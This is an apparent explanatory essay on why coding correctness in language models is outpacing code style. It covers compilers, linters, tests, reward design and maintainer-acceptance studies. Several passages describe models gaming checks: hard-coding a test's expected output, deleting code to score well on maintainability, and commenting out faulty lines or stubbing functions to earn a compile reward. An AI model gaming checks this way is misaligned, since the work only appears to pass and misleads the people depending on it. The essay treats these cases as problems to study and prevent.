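# Why coding correctness in language models is improving faster than code style: compilers, linters and tests as sources of feedback

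## Correctness, style and automatic feedback: the basic ideas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a large share of new software. Programmers judge this code by two broad standards. *Functional correctness* is whether a program gives the right output for each input. *Code style* is how the program reads, including its layout, names and length, how it is divided into parts, and how well it suits the project around it. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that the two qualities are related but not interchangeable in model-written code.

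Many programmers think language models have improved faster at correctness than at style, and the usual explanation is automatic feedback. A compiler or a set of tests can expose a broken program within seconds and at almost no cost. Few tools can detect that a working program is clumsy. Whether this explanation holds depends on what "correctness" and "style" mean, and on how a tool's output changes the code a model writes.

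### Correctness is relative to a specification

A program is correct only with respect to a specification, a statement of what it must do. The specification may be an English sentence, a set of tests, a list of general properties or a formula in logic. In its most exact form, it consists of a precondition, which is the set of inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which is the relation that must hold between each input and its output. A program is functionally correct if, for every input that meets the precondition, it eventually stops and returns an output that meets the postcondition.

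A calendar, for example, needs a function that merges overlapping intervals to combine busy periods. The function takes a list of `[start, end]` pairs of numbers in which no start exceeds its end. It must return a list of intervals, ordered by start, that cover exactly the same points as the input and never touch or overlap. So `[[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]` becomes `[[1, 6], [8, 10]]`.

The phrase "merge overlapping intervals" leaves unclear whether to merge intervals that share only an endpoint. Under the rule above, `[1, 3]` and `[3, 5]` merge into `[1, 5]`. The same code would be wrong for another calendar that might need to keep them separate, since a meeting that ends at three does not clash with one that starts at three. The specification also doesn't cover malformed input such as `[6, 2]`, so a function may do anything with it and still be correct.

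The international standard for software quality (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines functional correctness more loosely, as the capability to provide accurate results to the intended users. Unlike the stricter definition, this one allows for the possibility that a program meets its specification perfectly but the specification is not what anybody wanted.

No tool can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets its specification. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Rice proved in 1951. People can still prove particular programs correct, but they usually test them on a sample of inputs instead. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, which comes from an *oracle* (anything that decides whether an output is right). In research on language models, "functionally correct" typically means that the code passed a given set of tests or matched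 a reference solution, as Bohr (2025) observes in *Show and Tell*. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. For an earlier paper also titled *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,557 distinct Python solutions by five models, now old, that had passed every test. They read the solutions by hand and rejected 286 as wrong.

### Two versions of one function

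Here are two Python functions that meet the interval specification. Version A is short and clear:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    """Merge overlapping [start, end] intervals, ordered by start."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
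    return merged
```

Version B returns the same output on every valid input:

```python
def process(data):
    try:
        tmp = sorted(data)
        count = len(tmp)
        res = []
        for x in tmp:
            if res and x[0] <= res[-1][1]:
                res[-1] = [res[-1][0], max(res[-1][1], x[1])]
            else:
                res.append([x[0], x[1]])
        res2 = []
        for x in res:
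            if res2 and x[0] <= res2[-1][1]:
                res2[-1] = [res2[-1][0], max(res2[-1][1], x[1])]
            else:
                res2.append([x[0], x[1]])
        return res2
    except Exception:
        return []
```

Both functions sort the intervals by start and then go through them, either extending the last interval in the result or adding a new one. A reader can't tell from the names `process`, `data`, `tmp` and `res` that version B deals with intervals. Version B also never uses its variable `count`. Its second loop is a copy of the first and has no effect, because the first has already merged all overlapping intervals. The whole body is inside a catch-all exception handler that returns an empty list on any error, although no valid input causes one.

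Code style is whatever can differ between two source texts while the required behaviour stays the same. The idea is close to refactoring, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes as changing the internal structure of software to make it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. But The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring* reports the objection that almost any real change to code risks altering something observable.

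Version B is an example. Suppose one entry is missing, so that the input is `[[1, 3], None]`. Version A stops with an error. Version B returns an empty list, so a calendar that relies on it shows a free day. This difference is observable, but the specification does not cover such inputs, so both functions still count as correct and the handler counts as a fault of style. If the specification also required an error on malformed input, version B would be incorrect even though its code had not changed. This is why the definition is limited to *required* behaviour, and why the specification determines which faults count as style.

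Wang and colleagues define style differently, as a personal habit in writing source code, visible in features such as layout and choice of algorithm. This definition suits their comparison of models with human programmers, but it does not separate style from correctness.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing correctness from style. Bohr asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 160 times for the same small tool, which validates and summarises data files, and varied only the standing instructions: none, a demand for minimal code, two short example functions, or both the demand and the examples. Nearly all the programs worked whatever the instructions, but their length, documentation and defensive code varied considerably. This evidence is limited because the experiment covered only one task and one model.

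### Four layers of style

We can divide code style into four layers: formatting, rules that can be encoded in a tool, structure, and fit with a codebase. Tools can check some of these far more easily than others.

Formatting means indentation, spacing, line breaks and line length. A formatter, a program that rewrites layout automatically, can handle nearly all of it without changing what the code does. Programmers argue about which formatting rules are right, but having a rule matters more than which one it is. Schwartz makes this point about indent width and line length limits in *Style Guides and Rules*, a chapter on practice at Google, where the value of these rules lies in consistency. Versions A and B have the same formatting, and B looks tidy at a glance.

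Some rules go beyond layout but are exact enough for a tool to apply by reading the source. The usual tool is a linter, which reports violations of a list of such rules. The unused `count` breaks a common rule, and the catch-all handler breaks another. Many projects also require type annotations, which declare what kind of value each argument holds. Neither function has them, so Version A would break a rule in those projects too.

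Structure is how an author divides the work into parts and names them. Duplication, overly long functions and unnecessary abstraction are structural faults. Version B's second loop is one, because anyone who later changes how the function treats touching intervals has to find and edit both copies. Its vague names are another. A tool can enforce lower case and underscores, but Schwartz gives Google's rule that names be "as descriptive as possible, within reason" as an example of one that calls for judgement. Removing duplication can also go too far. A solution with an `Interval` class, a `MergeStrategy` interface and a factory for choosing between strategies might not repeat a single line, but for most purposes it would be worse than version A. Much of *maintainability*, the ease with which people or agents can understand and change code later, depends on structure.

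Code can score well on a linter and still be badly structured. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of how well models maintain software, compares working solutions by models and by people using Pylint, a linter for Python, and the Maintainability Index. The index is a formula based on a program's length, its branching and its counts of operators and operands. The models' code tended to score better than people's on Pylint but worse on the index. The index is crude, but this difference is a reason to measure linter compliance and structure separately.

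The remaining layer is how well code fits a particular codebase and its design. Version A is good code, but it would be a poor contribution to a project that already has a shared function for merging ranges. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by AI agents. One of the team's rules is to prefer shared utility packages to hand-rolled helpers, and another fixes the direction in which the application's layers may depend on one another. Neither rule would mean much outside that repository. Google's C++ guide bans exceptions, which programmers elsewhere use freely. Schwartz adds that consistency at Google starts locally, with the norms of a file taking precedence over those of the team, then the project, then the whole codebase. The same function can therefore be right in one place and wrong in another, and a reviewer can't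 tell which from the function alone. In code review at Google, one engineer confirms that a change does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase separately approves it as appropriate there.

The borders between layers can shift. Lopopolo's team turned design questions into rules a tool can check by having its AI agents write custom linters for dependency directions, naming conventions and file sizes.

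### Why efficiency and security stand apart

Speed and security also vary between programs that return the same outputs, and many writers group them with style as code quality. They are better kept separate, because both are properties of the running program. Someone without access to the source can discover that a program is slow or insecure by running it, but can't discover that a variable has a vague name. Version B's extra loop adds a little running time. A version that compared every interval with every other would take time proportional to the square of the list's length, making it impractical for a million intervals even if the code were elegant.

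ISO/IEC also lists performance efficiency, the capability to work within specified limits of time and resources, as a characteristic separate from functional suitability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, follows the standard in treating correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security as four separate dimensions and does not combine them into one score.

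Efficiency and security also have automatic measures. A profiler records where a program spends its time, and a scripted attack either succeeds or fails. Counting them as style would make style look easier to check than it is.

### Where a verdict can act

A *check* is an automatic procedure that takes code and returns a verdict. The verdict leads to improvement only when a person or program acts on it, which can happen at three stages of a coding model's development and use: data curation, reinforcement learning, and work as an agent. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers these stages in order.

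One way to use automatic feedback is to select training data. Developers can run a check on a collection of programs, or on a model's own attempts, and train only on those that pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes Repairity, a program-repair system that uses tests mainly in this way. The model learns to imitate the programs that passed but doesn't receive the test results.

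A check can also supply the reward in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a model makes many attempts at a task, the check scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Masud and colleagues advise developers to base the reward for writing code on compiling and running it whenever they can. They recommend using learned judgements only for secondary goals and, where possible, only on code that already works.

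The third place is the *agent loop*, after training is over. The model writes code, runs tools on it, reads their output and revises the code, all without changing its weights. The wording of the output matters. For example, the custom linters in Lopopolo's project have error messages that tell the agent how to fix the fault. A simpler arrangement, *best-of-n sampling*, draws several solutions and keeps the one that a ranking procedure ranks highest.

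Suppose we use a test suite for the interval function, however thorough, in each of these places. Versions A and B both pass, so both stay in the training data and earn the same reward. An agent that has written version B sees no failures and stops. The tests push hard towards code that merges intervals correctly, but not towards version A over version B.

### What makes a check useful

Some checks can drive far more improvement than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, verification takes seconds, many solutions can be verified at once, verification has little noise, and scores are fine enough to rank solutions. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy gives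 three conditions: an AI must be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

The "law" is a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by arguing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few measurements of progress on tasks that are hard to verify, and the law needs these for comparison.

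Both lists are mainly about training. In an agent loop, a check also needs to explain what went wrong. A model trained against a check may also learn to game it, a danger that neither list explicitly includes. For all three uses, a check should use little compute, run quickly, give repeatable results, identify the specific fault and be hard to game.

The cost of feedback is separate from its speed. Running a test suite for the interval function costs almost nothing and takes well under a second. A senior engineer's review may take only minutes, but the engineer's time is expensive. Waiting a year to see whether the function is easy to modify costs almost nothing but is far too slow. Reinforcement learning has the greatest need for feedback that is both cheap and fast, because each task requires scoring many attempts. Slower checks are acceptable for filtering data, because developers run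 the filter once and keep the result.

Feedback is repeatable if the same code gets the same verdict each time. Tests of version A are repeatable. Timing is less so. Kadam cites measurements in which a program's running time varied by 12% from run to run, while its count of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. Human judgments can be even less repeatable. Wang and colleagues had three experienced Python programmers classify the style differences between model-written and human-written code, and their average disagreement rate was 37.6% before they discussed the cases.

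A bare "failed" is enough for a filter and can serve as a reward, but an agent needs to know where the problem is. Kadam describes EffiLearner, a system that feeds performance measurements back to a model so it can speed up its own programs. When CodeLlama-70B received only total time and memory use, its revised programs ran 51.9% longer, but with a line-by-line profile they ran 9.6% shorter. For the interval function, a comparably specific message would be that the input `[[1, 3], [3, 5]]` should give `[[1, 5]]` but was returned unchanged, which strongly suggests that a `<` should be `<=`.

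To *game* a check is to raise its score without achieving what the check was meant to measure. If the only test of the interval function is the example `[[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]`, then a function that ignores its input and always returns `[[1, 6], [8, 10]]` passes. Checks on quality have the same weakness. Kadam's review describes deleted code that scored perfectly on maintainability, and models that ended up writing trivial programs after reinforcement learning. Wei's "low noise" covers only part of this problem. A score may track quality closely on code that people wrote in good faith but stop tracking it once a model trains against it, because training favours whatever scores well, including bad programs with high scores. A second test input would catch the function that always returns the same answer. A score that counts an analyser's warnings is harder to fix without adding another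 kind of check, because an empty program produces no warnings. In the studies Kadam reviewed, feedback from analysers preserved correctness mainly when the code also had to pass tests.

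## Is correctness really improving faster than style?

Discussions of the gap between correctness and style tend to conflate the claim that models' code is worse in style than in correctness with the claim that its style is improving more slowly. Either could be true without the other. For example, style might trail correctness by a constant amount while both improve at the same rate.

Testing these claims requires a measure of style to compare with test scores. Static analysis covers only part of style, and its measures can disagree, as Pylint and the Maintainability Index did in *SWE-CI*. A broader measure is whether a maintainer, someone responsible for a project, accepts a proposed change.

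### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue description, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automatic grader then runs tests, and the patch passes or fails.

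METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. Together they covered 95 of the benchmark's issues and reviewed 296 *pull requests*, or proposed changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

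Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that failed to check the grader. These covered 27 issues, and the grader had wrongly failed a good patch in only one of them. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They worked in GitHub as usual, but without the project's automatic tests and linters, which METR could not run on old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

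Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about minor changes. METR treated 68% as the best score a patch's author could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

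On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain this gap, which appeared in all three projects.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. We can estimate the underlying rates from the two gaps. Let *p* be the average percentage of patches that passed the tests and *m* the percentage that maintainers accepted. Then *p* − *m* = 34.9 and *p* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2, so *p* is about 58 and *m* about 23. Maintainers accepted about two in five of the patches that passed the tests, compared with about two in three of the human ones.

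METR also expressed the gap in terms of a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions.

### What the maintainers objected to

The 24.2 points reflect failures of correctness as well as poor style. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which METR classed as poor code quality. Others had correctness failures that the tests had missed: they did not properly fix the issue, or they fixed it but broke something else.

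The mix changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, but more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. In this sequence, style still seems to be improving, but a step later than correctness. GPT-5 fits this pattern less well, because its code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, including the older Claude Opus 4.

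METR cautions that each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the study shows what the models did by default rather than the best they could do. Bohr's experiment also suggests that prompting matters, since standing instructions alone changed the length and documentation of working programs. The review was also not fully realistic, because the issues were old and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged.

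These limits don't matter much for the claim about level. Maintainers found model-written code that passed the tests much less acceptable than code people wrote for the same projects, and poor quality was one of the main reasons.

### How much slower was the improvement?

The claim that correctness is improving faster has weaker support. METR fitted one straight line to test scores by release date and another to acceptance rates, then compared their slopes. The table gives the average gap and the difference in slope, both in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive difference in slope means test scores rose faster.

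| Patches compared | Average gap | Difference in yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

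In the main analysis, acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 20. The second row keeps only models that were the best available when they came out. This removes GPT-5, which had pulled the acceptance trend down because it came late and had weak code quality. Without it, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error three times as large as the estimate.

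The results also differ between projects. Test scores pulled ahead in Sphinx and pytest, but the estimate for scikit-learn has the opposite sign, although it is noisy. METR also compared how quickly the two time horizons were doubling, but the uncertainty was too wide for it to draw a conclusion about the rate.

Even these standard errors are too small, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the human baseline, which rests on 47 patches. With so few patches, the true human approval rate could easily be as low as 55% or as high as 81%, which would put the main estimate at roughly 5 or 13 points a year, respectively. METR itself calls the evidence on the rate weak.

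The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* used METR's acceptance rates alone to conclude that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared how well simple curves predicted the rates, leaving out one model at a time, fitting each curve to the others and predicting the missing rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a rising line and 0.0117 for a single step up near the end of 2024 with no change afterwards. A flat line predicted best, with an error of 0.0100.

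The comparison does not establish that acceptance stayed flat while test scores rose. If it had, the claim that style improves more slowly would be much stronger than METR allows. The three errors correspond to typical misses of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the curves predict almost equally well. With only five models, the method also favours flat lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much older than the others, so predicting its rate from them means extending a sloping line well beyond the data, where a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The test scores had also levelled off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing patches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, and the last three models had 60, 61 and 63. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged that newer models might be better, and that no one had yet measured their acceptance rates as carefully.

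### The tests run out, and FrontierCode

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study, has since lost most of its use for measuring progress. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of contamination, meaning that the models' training data probably included the tasks or their solutions. By September, the leading system passed 97% of the benchmark, according to Kadam. That leaves only three points to gain, so almost any measure of style will now improve faster.

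Benchmark makers responded partly by testing more than correctness. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, that tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the patch works without breaking anything, passes the project's build and linters, includes meaningful tests written by the model, changes only what it needs to, and is readable and follows the project's conventions. Tests and scripts check some of these criteria, and a language model grades the rest against the maintainer's written instructions.

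Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a weighted signal of quality. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including blockers. Suppose the criteria for the interval function are passing the tests (a blocker worth five points), not duplicating logic (three points) and using descriptive names (two points). Version A scores 100% and version B scores 50%. A version as elegant as A that failed to merge touching intervals would score zero.

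The benchmark therefore has two summary figures. The pass rate is the share of attempts that clear every blocker, and the score also reflects the other criteria. Comparing the two across successive models could show whether quality was keeping up, but Cognition usually announces only the score. Cognition (2026) did report both for Claude Sonnet 5, which had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. The model lost 42.4 points by missing blockers and only 3.8 on the other criteria. Kadam reports a similar "quality penalty" of 1.25 to 7.59 points on FrontierCode for current leading models.

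These figures don't show that style is nearly solved. The pass rate measures more than correctness, because some blockers concern style or scope, including one in a logging task that rejects code with the right behaviour. A patch that passes its blockers has also already earned their weight in the score, and it keeps those points even if it fails other criteria. In the example above, version B keeps half its score despite failing both style criteria. A single pair of figures also can't show change over time.

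The scores have risen. Lu and colleagues reported that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 3.8%. Cognition then revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the new version also gives zero to any attempt that uses the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a page that contains the solution.

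On all the tasks of version 1.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.0% and its successor Claude Sonnet 5 scored 56.2%, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 64.9%. These comparisons, all on one version of one benchmark, suggest that models are still getting better at writing code that people would merge. They don't isolate style, since a model can raise its score just by making fewer functional mistakes.

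In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers per task, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. That is mostly a matter of correctness. Cognition published the scores of eight models on both versions:

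| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

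The left-hand column appears to cover only the hardest 100 tasks of version 1.1, since Kimi K3 scored 58.2% on all 150.

### Do better models write cleaner code?

Whether a maintainer accepts code always depends on both its style and its correctness. Static analysis can separate the two, but it covers less of style. The largest comparison of this kind, the 2026 paper *Beyond Functional Correctness*, examined 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote to solve problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. The researchers ran Pylint, SonarQube (which reports maintainability, reliability and security issues) and Radon (which measures length and complexity) on one program per model for each problem.

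Models that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex programs, which also broke more of Pylint's rules on conventions and structure. But programs that passed the tests had a better average Maintainability Index than programs that failed, and fewer maintainability issues in SonarQube. Length explains part of this apparent conflict, because a longer program has more places for a tool to find fault. In correct programs by Qwen3-235B-A22B, Pylint reported an average of 5.2 findings per solution for easy problems and 13.9 for hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8.

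Correct programs still differed greatly after the researchers adjusted for length. On hard problems, correct programs by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had about 95 Pylint warnings per 100 lines, while those by OpenAI's o3 had fewer than one. The results also depended on the benchmark. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short functions, models that were more often correct also tended to write cleaner code.

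The newest models in that paper date from about mid-2025. Kadam tested thirteen models that were current in October 2026, measuring correctness on contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen. The models that solved more contest problems wrote code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Ratings of the code by another language model also rose with correctness (correlation 0.90). Efficiency hardly changed with capability.

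This is the best evidence that style improves as models become more capable, even without special instructions. An earlier paper from the company that makes SonarQube, which Kadam cites, found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. The range of models may explain some of the disagreement. Kadam's thirteen run from fairly weak open models to the strongest commercial ones, and a correlation is easier to see across a wide range.

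A strong correlation doesn't mean that two things improve at the same speed. Among Kadam's models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved at most 28% of the contest problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 66%. Claude Opus 5.5's share of unsolved problems was therefore less than half that of gpt-oss, but its rate of maintainability issues was only about a quarter lower, at 21.4 per thousand lines against 29.2. In this comparison, style improves with capability, but less than correctness does.

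### Why the answer depends on the scale

Even that last comparison is between the share of problems left unsolved and the density of linter warnings. There's no reason to think that halving one is as hard as halving the other, or that zero is the right target for both. An unsolved problem is always a failure, but a linter may report a missing docstring in a program that is clear without one.

Percentage points are no more reliable, because their meaning depends on how hard the tasks are. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 27.8 points on version 2.0, although only the tasks and criteria changed. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of the original benchmark and 59.6% on the full set of version 1.1. A year's progress on a test benchmark can differ from a year's progress on a quality benchmark for the same reason.

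METR's study avoids part of this problem by applying both standards to the same patches. But which measure improved faster still depends on whether improvement is counted in percentage points or relative to the starting value. The adjusted and unadjusted trends in the table imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. In the middle year of the study, the fitted lines go from about 44% to 72% for tests and from 24% to 43% for acceptance, which is a smaller rise in points for acceptance but a larger one relative to its starting value.

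Test scores improved faster than acceptance rates both in points and by the share of failures removed. The failure rate halved for tests but fell by only a quarter for acceptance. Relative to their starting values, however, acceptance rates grew slightly faster, by about three quarters compared with about two thirds for test scores. All three calculations are correct. The share of failures removed is probably most useful near the top of a scale and proportional growth near the bottom, and here the two series were at different points on the scale.

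The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is a better measure of style than the gap in percentage points between the pass rate and the acceptance rate. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, that gap would widen whenever more patches passed, even if the typical passing patch stayed the same. On METR's fitted lines, adjusted acceptance rose from about 56% of passing patches to about 60% during that middle year. By this measure, the quality of working code barely improved while the amount of it rose steeply. The estimate is rough, and some of the rejected patches had functional faults. It may also understate the progress of later models, because they were passing tests on harder issues, where a clean solution is more difficult.

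There is good evidence that models do worse on style than on correctness, at least in patches to established projects. Style probably also improved more slowly in models from mid-2024 to late 2025, but this has not been shown beyond reasonable doubt and depends partly on the scale used to measure improvement. For the 2026 models, the published figures show both improving, and Kadam's comparison suggests that correctness has improved more. Settling the question would require a fixed set of tasks, a human baseline much larger than 47 patches, and separate assessments of behaviour and style for each new model.

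## Compilers and type checkers

Compiler feedback is among the easiest automatic feedback on code to obtain. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, but first it checks that the code follows the rules of the language. This check requires no test inputs and no oracle. A type checker, which may be part of a compiler or a separate program, checks that code uses each kind of data in ways that make sense.

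### What a compiler checks

A compiler first parses the text into a tree of statements and expressions, and reports syntax errors such as a missing bracket. It then links each use of a name to a definition, so a call to an undefined function is an error.

Next, the compiler checks types. A type describes the values an expression can have, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of numbers. The compiler works out the type of each expression and checks that every operation can handle the types of its inputs. In `start <= merged[-1][1]`, for example, the two sides must have types the language can compare.

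Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, adds rules about memory. Every value has one owner at a time. If a calendar passes its list of busy periods to a function that takes ownership, the calendar can't use the list afterwards. It can lend the list instead, which is called borrowing. At any moment, a value can have either one reference that allows changes or any number of read-only references, and no reference may outlast the value. A Rust version of the interval function therefore can't keep a reference that allows changes to the last merged interval, add another interval to the list and then use the reference again. Adding an interval may move the list in memory, leaving the reference pointing at the old location.

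Rust, Java and TypeScript (JavaScript with types) are *statically typed*, meaning the compiler checks types before the program runs. In *dynamically typed* languages such as Python, Ruby and JavaScript, a type error normally appears only when the program reaches the faulty line. Python programmers can get earlier warnings by adding type annotations and running a separate checker such as mypy.

### From message to repair

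Suppose a model writes version A of the interval function with annotations but puts each new interval in round brackets. In Python, these create a tuple, a sequence that can't be changed.

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals: list[list[float]]) -> list[list[float]]:
    """Merge overlapping [start, end] intervals, ordered by start."""
    merged: list[list[float]] = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
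        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

Mypy reports:

```text
intervals.py:8: error: Argument 1 to "append" of "list" has incompatible
type "tuple[float, float]"; expected "list[float]"  [arg-type]
```

The message gives the location (line 8), the rule broken (an argument must have a type the function accepts), the type found and the type expected. Changing `(start, end)` to `[start, end]` fixes the error.

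A test on `[[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]` would also fail, but its error message would be less useful. Python stores the first interval as a tuple and stops at line 6, where the code tries to change it. Line 6 is correct, so the model has to work backwards to the mistake on line 8. A test on an empty list would pass.

Type checking also covers lines that no test reaches. A type checker usually reports each separate type error in a program, whereas a failing test often reveals only the first fault because the program stops there. But the type checker can find this mistake only because the annotations state what `merged` should contain. They are a partial specification, and by default mypy skips the body of any function without annotations.

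### Compile success as a reward

In training, a compiler can distinguish between attempts that tests treat alike. As Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, code that can't be parsed and code that runs but fails every test both earn a test reward of zero. This is a problem for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's *advantage* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

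advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every attempt scores zero, none has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the task.

Some developers therefore reward partial progress. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast programs, gives a reward of −0.05 when the model produces no program, 0 when the program doesn't compile, 0.05 when it crashes and 0.10 when it runs but returns the wrong output. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which concerns programming languages with little training data, gives code with compiler errors a small reward that shrinks as the number of errors grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for each step that reduces the number of reported errors.

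These small rewards can have large effects because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 0 and the eighth scores 0.10 because it compiles but returns a wrong answer. The eighth attempt's advantage is about 2.65, the same as if it had been correct and scored 1. So when no attempt passes the tests, training can push as hard towards code that merely compiles as it normally would towards correct code.

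In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested compile success as the only reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,110 compilation failures from an internal build system and evaluated it on 400 others. The share of patches that compiled rose sharply and then fell back, while the share that correctly repaired the fault stagnated or dropped slightly. A model can earn this reward without repairing the fault, by commenting out the faulty line or replacing a function with a stub.

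Their alternative reward gave half a point for compiling and another half if a second model judged the patch equivalent to the developer's repair. Combined with scores for individual steps, it raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5% to 53.5%. The half point for compiling contributed little to this gain. In a separate comparison, the share was 48.0% with partial credit and 47.5% when the reward required both conditions.

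In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models only when their code passed a type check. On HumanEval, the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote well-typed code more often, but the share of its programs that passed the tests fell by 3.7 percentage points. The larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, passed about as many tests as before.

### Compiler messages in an agent loop

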